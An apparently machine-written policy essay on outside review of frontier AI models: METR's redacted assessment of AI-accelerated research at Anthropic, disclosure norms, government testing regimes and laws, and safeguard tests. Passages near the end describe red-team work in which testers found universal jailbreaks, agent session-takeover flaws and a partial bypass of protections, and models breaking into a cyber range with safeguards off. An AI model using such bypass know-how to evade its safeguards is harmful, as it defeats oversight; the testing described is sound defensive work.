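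METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even an accurate figure would not measure how fast the company's models were improving, because a researcher who writes an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run.

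The evaluators found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also report METR's understanding that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might change soon.

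METR had also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than double. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

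A companion post, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered that the report understated the acceleration. This is perhaps the best evidence so far that reviewers with private access can correct what a company tells the public.

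### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because readers have to trust METR's interpretation of the evidence as well as its accuracy in reporting it.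 METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Readers can still check some of the argument. METR published the main benchmark estimate with the alternatives that weaken it, so readers can see that the figure of 1.9 depends on how the analysis is set up. METR's chart also includes unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump and otherwise kept its old pace, but that the unreleased models make this hard to maintain. However, nobody outside the company can run those models, so the most important points on the chart are the hardest to verify.

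A reader can also compare Anthropic's public risk report with METR's account of the private one, but cannot recalculate the 80% estimate, which was METR's subjective judgement and drew on hidden evidence. The finding about bottlenecks, which bears directly on whether the acceleration will continue, is even harder to check. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so the public has to rely almost entirely on METR's statement.

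Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. The company's agreement gives some reassurance that METR did not misread the data badly, but less that its conclusions are right, because Anthropic and METR looked at the same evidence and could have made the same mistake.

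### Disclosing the limits of a review

A reviewer who can't publish the evidence can still state what access it had and for how long, who paid for the review, and what the developer removed. A reader can then judge how far to trust the result. At OpenAI, Apollo Research and Transluce secured versions of the right to disclose these details.

Without METR's statements about what was redacted, three of its reports would have looked about equally well supported. METR redacted parts of its GPT-5 report, including details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato listed these redactions and added that none had affected METR's conclusions. For its pilot study of agents at four companies, METR wrote each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial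 control. METR then stated that nothing redacted had been important to its conclusions, except where the public report noted otherwise. In November, METR had to state that redacted material had been important to its conclusions about Anthropic.

The right to redact also puts some pressure on a developer to leave enough evidence in the report to make a favourable finding persuasive. Readers will discount the finding if the reviewer admits that most of its basis is missing. The pressure is weaker when the finding is unfavourable, because the developer may be happy for readers to discount it.

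A reviewer's statement about whether redactions mattered doesn't let readers examine the evidence and reach a different conclusion, and a careless reviewer can honestly write that the redactions did not matter. But such a statement takes little effort and reveals no trade secrets, so it is hard to think of a good reason for a developer to refuse it. A reviewer who cannot get the right to publish one written into the contract should probably turn down the work.

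### OpenAI's principles and the reporting formats

OpenAI published its priorities and principles for third-party assessments on 22 September, three weeks before the Reuters story. According to Constantin, Lama Ahmad's document sets out four areas for assessment and seven principles. The first area is the company's safety cases, which OpenAI expects several assessors to divide among themselves by expertise. In another, assessors would test whether safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them and stop the model from giving dangerous help with cyberattacks or biology. OpenAI also wants authorised tests of how agents behave around access controls and sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them.

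OpenAI expects each claim in a safety case to name the risks and conditions it covers. This helps readers as well as assessors, because a precise claim is easier to prove wrong than one as vague as "the model is safe." For example, a test could disprove the claim that the monitoring catches at least 95% of a certain kind of sabotage.

OpenAI wants time to fix problems before the findings are published, and it may request redactions. This leaves unclear who decides if the assessor disagrees. Transluce's terms for the November pilot are better on this point because they include a dispute procedure, although every step of it takes place within OpenAI.

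Researchers have proposed standard formats to make gaps in evaluation reports visible. *Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) recommends that every report state who the auditors are, what they set out to examine, what methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others can review the result. Most of the existing reports it examined left out important context, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest or their level of access to the model.

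STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets out what a developer should disclose about dangerous-capability tests in a document such as a system card, beginning with chemical and biological benchmarks. The disclosures include what each test measures, how the developer ran it, and how the result affected decisions. The authors consulted 23 experts and provide a three-page template.

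The two formats suit different documents. An audit card would help most with a report like METR's, where the main uncertainty is about the conditions of the review. STREAM would help most with a system card, where the developer chooses what to include and a reader may see only a score. If a developer wrote that outside experts had "tested the model for biological risks", a reader could use the STREAM template to see at once which details were missing. Neither format can make a company disclose confidential information. METR's November assessment, for example, already describes its access, its methods and most of its limits, but omits the main evidence.

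### The case for secrecy

The simplest reason to withhold part of a report is that people could misuse it. A report that explains how to get past a filter for biological weapons would help people who want to do so, at least until the company fixes the filter. Readers lose little if the report gives the type of fault and its severity first and the details later.

Anthropic's argument about rivals concerns safety as well as profit. If METR is right that AI is accelerating AI research, publishing the methods behind the acceleration would be dangerous, because it would help other developers go faster, including ones that take fewer precautions. On this view, the case for withholding the evidence gets stronger as the findings get more alarming.

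The argument is persuasive, but it would justify withholding almost anything about the speed of research, and Anthropic applied it to its own case. The company also had commercial reasons for secrecy, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and details of its methods would have been valuable to competitors even if they had no bearing on safety. An outsider can't tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company's business.

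Security is another concern. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive and treats both incidents as near misses. These attacks are a good reason to limit what evaluators store, but a much weaker reason to limit what they publish, because redacting a secret from a report still leaves it in the evaluator's files.

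A rule that forced companies to publish all their test results could discourage them from looking for problems, so it would have to require the tests too.

### The case for publishing the evidence

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued for "evidence transparency" six weeks before the Anthropic assessment. Cotra accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, but wants readers to see enough evidence to form their own views on hard scientific questions.

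Cotra sees three benefits in publication. Companies could learn from one another's safety practices, which is difficult now because sharing them privately with competitors raises legal and social problems. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress than company staff do, could join the debate. Readers could also judge the evaluators, including METR, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. If most of METR's best evidence is secret, its published reports would look similar whether it was rigorous or overconfident.

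Cotra does not ask for everything to be published. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach included an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code. The acceleration study was harder to publish this way because the evidence of risk overlapped with trade secrets. One of Reuters' sources said this overlap caused arguments and redactions. In October, Anthropic had given compute and training information as examples of what it could not publish, and METR needed both kinds of information to assess the speed of research.

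The rivals argument also depends on one company disclosing while the others stay silent. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China agree to let each other see all AI research. Everyone could see whatever any one researcher could see, so no developer would lose ground by being the only one to publish. The two governments are nowhere near such an agreement, and it would make dangerous methods more widely available. Still, the proposal shows that much of the case for secrecy comes from competition, which governments can change.

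For now, companies have a strong case for keeping methods secret but a fairly weak one for withholding conclusions and rough magnitudes. A rival learns little from knowing that METR examined a particular bottleneck and found that it would not become a constraint for at least a year. Training secrets also lose value as the field moves on, so a redaction could expire after a fixed period, perhaps 12 months, unless the company gives a new reason for keeping it. Readers would get the evidence late, but they could then check whether the evaluator had judged it well.

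### Readers between the company and the public

A company can still share material too sensitive to publish with people who do not work for its management. METR has proposed graded disclosure to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to PulseAugur, an automated summary service. A board committee is the easiest audience to arrange, and one at OpenAI already receives Transluce's full findings. Committee members can keep the material confidential, but they also have a duty to the company.

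A second evaluator could read the unredacted report and state publicly whether its conclusions follow. This would help with the problem METR described, because readers would no longer depend on one group's judgement. It would work best if the second evaluator had different funders and had not already taken a public position on the question. Each additional reader also increases the risk of a leak.

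Legislators have more power but usually less expertise. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report. In Britain, the House of Commons committee on business and trade asked Anthropic for it on 27 November, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company that the omitted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

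The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted the case against publication but pointed out that it did not rule out confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee. He asked for a private copy by 11 December and added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns about AI companies putting competition ahead of public safety.

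Byrne's distinction is sound, because Anthropic's stated reason is that rivals could use the information, and a committee that kept the report confidential would not pass it to them. The company could reasonably object that politicians' offices are easier to break into than its own, or that members would struggle to interpret training data. It could meet both objections by letting the committee read the report on Anthropic's premises with a technical adviser from the AI Security Institute, which already works with the company on the security of its models.

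## Submission to governments and what the law requires

Governments can also test models themselves. The United States and Britain have institutes that examine new models, often before release, but developers submit their models voluntarily. The European Union, China and some American states have passed laws that bind developers, although most require documents rather than access to the model.

### How a model reaches the American testers

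The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST. It signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Those agreements were not legally binding, according to Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's plans for AI.

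NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the tests work. A developer gives the centre access to a model before the public can use it, and frequently supplies a version with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments, which helps when the test questions are secret. The centre can also test a model again after release.

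By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The announcement does not list them, so the number is evidence of activity but not of results. NIST expects the agreements to drive "voluntary product improvements" and to inform the government about AI capabilities and international competition. A test may therefore be useful to the government even if the developer changes nothing.

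The tests focus on national security risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. A model could do well on them and still give ordinary users bad medical advice.

### What the centre cannot do

No law requires a developer to submit a model to the centre, and a company that has agreed to do so can withdraw at any time. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* adds that the centre cannot subpoena documents or delay a release. A company that discovered a dangerous ability in its model could legally skip the review and release the model.

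Companies cooperate partly because they fear mandatory testing or government punishment. Several draft bills would require testing, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. But The Next Web points out that an administration that prefers light regulation cannot threaten new laws very convincingly.

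Other parts of the government did restrict releases in 2026. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that in mid-June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that forced it to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that officials feared foreign adversaries would use Fable to attack American companies and infrastructure. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners. 高 reports that officials approved each partner individually.

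The centre cannot block a release, but the American government may in effect be able to do so through export controls. These restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and a company that cannot check the nationality of every user may have to switch a model off for everyone.

The companies had no published standard to meet. On 4 August, five Democratic senators demanded answers about the government's oversight. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Senator Warner's office, 2026) calls that oversight unpredictable and its standards opaque. The senators' letter, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026), warns that customers may turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" government process can suddenly cut off American ones.

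In Bovens's terms, the centre can question a developer but cannot impose consequences. Export-control officials can impose very serious consequences, but a developer does not know in advance what it will have to justify. A single body with both powers and published rules would come much closer to accountability.

### The unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for submitting models. The order's text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

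1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
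4. The government and the developer together select the partners that will get early access.

The American order allows up to 30 days for review before release to the trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Many accounts, including SiliconANGLE's, instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The 30-day maximum contains about 21 working days, which is close to the 20-working-day minimum that the European code considers appropriate for most evaluations.

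Only a model's hacking ability can make it a covered model, so one that was dangerously good at biology but poor at cyberattacks would fall outside the framework. The order also rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence for new models. An earlier, stricter plan would have required a 90-day review, according to The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

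Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not release it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* cited an official who confirmed this but gave no details of the contents. On 4 August the White House showed the framework to more than ten companies. Forlini (2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with companies that might take part. 高 adds that the companies were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the text may not have been quite final.

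Advisers told the companies at the meeting that the tests would not cover open-weight models for now. This exempts the models for which testing before release matters most. Starting with closed models makes practical sense because the strongest models are closed and their developers already work with the government, but the exemption becomes harder to justify as open models improve.

On 9 September a coalition asked the president to publish the framework. Rocco, in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*, counts 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. The letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), also asks the government to develop the framework in the open. The coalition argues that secrecy favours the largest companies, which have seen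 the rules and can prepare for them. The White House mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Another group, Protect Democracy, sued to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released it.

The Next Web gives the best argument for secrecy, which is that a published framework could show adversaries what the government checks and what it misses. The administration had not made this argument publicly. It justifies keeping the test questions secret, but not who conducts the review, how long it takes or what happens if a model does badly. Developers need to know these things, and an attacker would gain little from them.

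### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 relies on the companies' own controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
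2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The external auditor therefore reports to the company's own board. A board committee can hold managers to account by questioning them and helping to remove them, but the four layers do not include a report to the government or the public. The accord may still be an improvement for a company that had no outside reviewer before.

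The accord adds no regulatory requirements, though according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) sums up its terms for the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The administration has not explained how it will monitor whether the companies are doing so.

Meta and NVIDIA signed the accord but were not among the five companies that had testing agreements with the centre in May. Microsoft had a testing agreement but did not sign the accord.

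### Government testers who answer to the White House

In the autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with Trump's preferred term for AI. Its independence came into doubt. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

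ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story of 8 November, reported that the White House arrangement was informal. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The earlier report had cited a White House official, so the two accounts do not appear to share sources.

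The centre was already weak. In April the White House pushed out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

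Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Next Web puts its staff at fewer than 200, but $10 million split among 200 people is only $50,000 each, so the true number is probably far lower.

Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Political control could also make the centre too harsh, if officials wanted to damage a company they were fighting. Being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money, as others argue, but that would be of little use to the public if nobody could read its reports.

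AP compares the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars. That agency publishes its results and sets safety standards for every manufacturer. If the centre at least published a summary of each test on a fixed schedule, outsiders would notice when one was missing.

### Britain's institute and the American request

The UK AI Security Institute is better funded than the American centre but has no more power to make developers submit their models. It tests leading models before release because their developers allow it, and in September 2026 it lost some of this access at another government's request.

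Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official explained the policy by saying, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The company said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access.

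The administration reversed its request within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. In December the institute published cyber tests of two OpenAI models with their safeguards off, which suggests that at least OpenAI was cooperating closely again.

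The institute had not offended either company, and there is no sign that either wanted to end the testing. But voluntary access depends on the goodwill of everyone who can put pressure on the developer, which here included a foreign government. The developer also has no legal duty it can cite to resist that pressure. If the law had required Anthropic to give the institute early access, the company could have told the White House that withholding the model would be illegal in an important market.

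Even with a British law, the United States could have used export controls to forbid the transfer, as it had already used them to keep Anthropic's models from foreigners. Britain could then have barred the company from selling the model in Britain, but it could not have forced the company to hand it over. A testing institute in a country without leading developers therefore needs both a domestic law and an agreement with the developers' home government.

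Goodwill can also restore access quickly, and it lets companies share what no law would require, such as a version of a model without safeguards. The reversal took less time than a court case would have, but during those weeks a government needed the US government's permission to find out what a new American model could do.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will.

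The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and document the results. It must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Code of Practice of July 2025 calls for outside evaluation, though the Act doesn't require it. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

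Under the Code, both the developer's own staff and qualified independent evaluators must test a systemic-risk model. The developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searches early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and finds nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

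Both exceptions are reasonable, since qualified evaluators are scarce and a minor update may not need a full review. But the developer first judges whether a model is similar enough or an evaluator qualified enough, so how well the exceptions work depends largely on how closely the Commission checks these claims.

The Code does not precisely define "appropriate" access, but it is more specific about testing after release. Signatories promise to give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules for publishing their findings, and not to train models on the evaluators' tests without permission. Several of these promises go further than the contracts described earlier.

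The developer sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time of release, or up to 15 working days later in some cases. The developer does not have to wait for approval before releasing the model.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. If documents do not settle a question, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model and its source code. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

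Models already on sale before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories. Reviewers have been trying to gain access to models at this internal stage by working on companies' premises.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers whose models used more than 10^26 operations in training, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

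A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it uses outside reviewers. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and states how far third-party evaluators took part. The law does not require external review, so a company that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so in the report.

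SB 53 covers models that companies use only internally. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

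The law also protects some employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who took the same concern to one would have to rely on other protections.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt such a company more than the fine.

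New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the California law, and it likewise requires large developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, so New York can penalize a developer for failing to report but cannot block the release of its model.

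The future of these laws is uncertain. 高 notes that a presidential order of December 2025 targeted state AI laws and raised the possibility of using federal funding to pressure states. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot".

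### China

China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. Any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots, must pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities before launch. The company applies to the provincial office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. That office examines the service, then passes the application to the national office. Apps that use a model already on file go through a simpler registration.

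The developer can do the security assessment itself or hire someone else, so an outside reviewer isn't compulsory here either. But officials can test the service before they accept the filing. A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 requires the developer to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

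A developer that breaks the rules can face penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, the regulator can issue a warning and order changes. It can suspend the service if the developer refuses to make them or the case is serious.

China's system shows that a government can review many models before release. It is weaker evidence that such a review would catch the dangers that concern METR or the British institute. Its test questions mainly check whether a chatbot produces forbidden content, and a model that can break into a network or deceive its developer might answer them perfectly. The measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they too leave internal use unreviewed. Some of the forbidden content is political speech, which shows how a government could misuse the power to approve models. A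 democratic country that copied the procedure would need a narrow list of dangers and a right of appeal.

### The bills in Congress

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals that would give the federal government some of these powers, but none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

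Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, even as revised, sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator could evaluate models and intervene against a dangerous one, but developers would have less guidance on what they had to achieve beforehand.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. This reverses the usual arrangement, as in the European Act, where a developer may release its model unless the Commission intervenes. The regulator would need enough evaluators to decide promptly. With a budget like the present centre's, it would have to choose between long delays and quick approvals based on the company's own tests.

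The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, giving embedded evaluation the legal backing that METR and Apollo lack. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

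The industry disagrees about what Congress should do. 高 reported in August that OpenAI wanted California, New York, Illinois and other states to pass similar laws, which Congress would later adopt as a single national standard. Anthropic called for mandatory tests and independent evaluation, and supported a power to block high-risk models. Google proposed an independent body, backed by the industry and supervised by the government, to check voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA opposed early restrictions on models themselves, arguing that open models increase competition and help defenders.

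### Who must submit, and who can block

In the table, "Documents" means a developer must report on the model but does not routinely have to provide access to it.

| Arrangement | Who must submit | To whom | Before or after release | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | Nobody; five companies had agreed by May 2026 | CAISSI | Both | Not CAISSI; other agencies have used export controls |
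| White House framework | Nobody; developers of closed models can volunteer | NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Nobody, under the framework itself |
| White House Accord | Nobody by law; six companies made the promise | An external auditor or evaluator | During training and deployment | No government body |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody | The institute | Both | Nobody |
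| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of systemic-risk models (documents); signatories also use outside evaluators | The AI Office; independent evaluators | Both | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but does not approve it first |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers (documents) | The public; Office of Emergency Services | By release, then regular reports and incidents | Nobody, under the act |
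| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers (documents) | The public; a new state office | By release, then incidents | Nobody, under the act |
| China's interim measures | Providers of most public chatbots | Cyberspace Administration of China | Before | The same regulator |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI (proposals) | Developers of frontier models | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | MONITOR requires approval before release | The new regulator |

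Congress could require developers to submit models for testing without giving the government power to block their release, though much of the argument in Washington treats the two as one question. A law could require every developer of a model above a certain threshold to give CAISSI access for 20 working days before release, and require CAISSI to publish a summary of its findings. The developer could no longer quietly skip the test, but could still release the model on the planned date. This would not stop a company that was determined to release a dangerous model, but the government, and soon afterwards the public, would know what the company had been told before it went ahead.

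## Whether review changes what developers do

A review can affect a developer in four ways: the developer fixes a fault, delays or limits a release, or changes a company policy, or an outside body imposes a consequence. Fixes are the easiest to find in the public record. They show that a review was useful, but they don't amount to accountability in Bovens's sense if the developer could have ignored the finding without facing consequences.

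### The safeguard tests of 2025

The best-documented fixes followed work by the American centre, CAISI, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI understand the system before it tested the released product. CAISI found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

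The flaws looked harmless at first because OpenAI's other protections seemed to block them. The centre then found a way round those protections that worked about half the time. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers initially dismissed the flaws, while OpenAI says the centre's own team did. If CyberScoop is right, the case is stronger evidence that OpenAI needed an outside reviewer. Either way, the product was already public when the centre found the flaws, so early access had not kept the flaws from reaching users.

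AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May to August, it attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI supplied helpful-only models and the reasoning of its monitoring software, and switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week.

AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product or its enforcement of the rules, and to others by retraining its filters. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, which get round the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. But developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

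The two institutes also tested the filters on Anthropic's Claude models. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had patched individual weaknesses, and that one finding had led it to restructure its safeguards against a whole class of attacks. NIST later cited both companies' posts as evidence that the centre's work had led to concrete security improvements.

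The companies and the institutes agree that the testing helped, though all of them benefit from saying so. OpenAI does not say how many reports led to no change, so outsiders cannot calculate how often a finding produced a fix. It also mentions no delay to either product. It describes the British work as a continuing collaboration not tied to a particular launch. That arrangement suits repeated repairs, but it includes no point at which a bad result would stop a launch.

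### The December 2026 cyber test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into). AISI's earlier ranges contained a planted weakness, but Zero Energy had none and followed many recommended security practices. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

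| OpenAI model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78% (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). A 78% rate would still be alarming in a network without a planted weakness. However, nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models.

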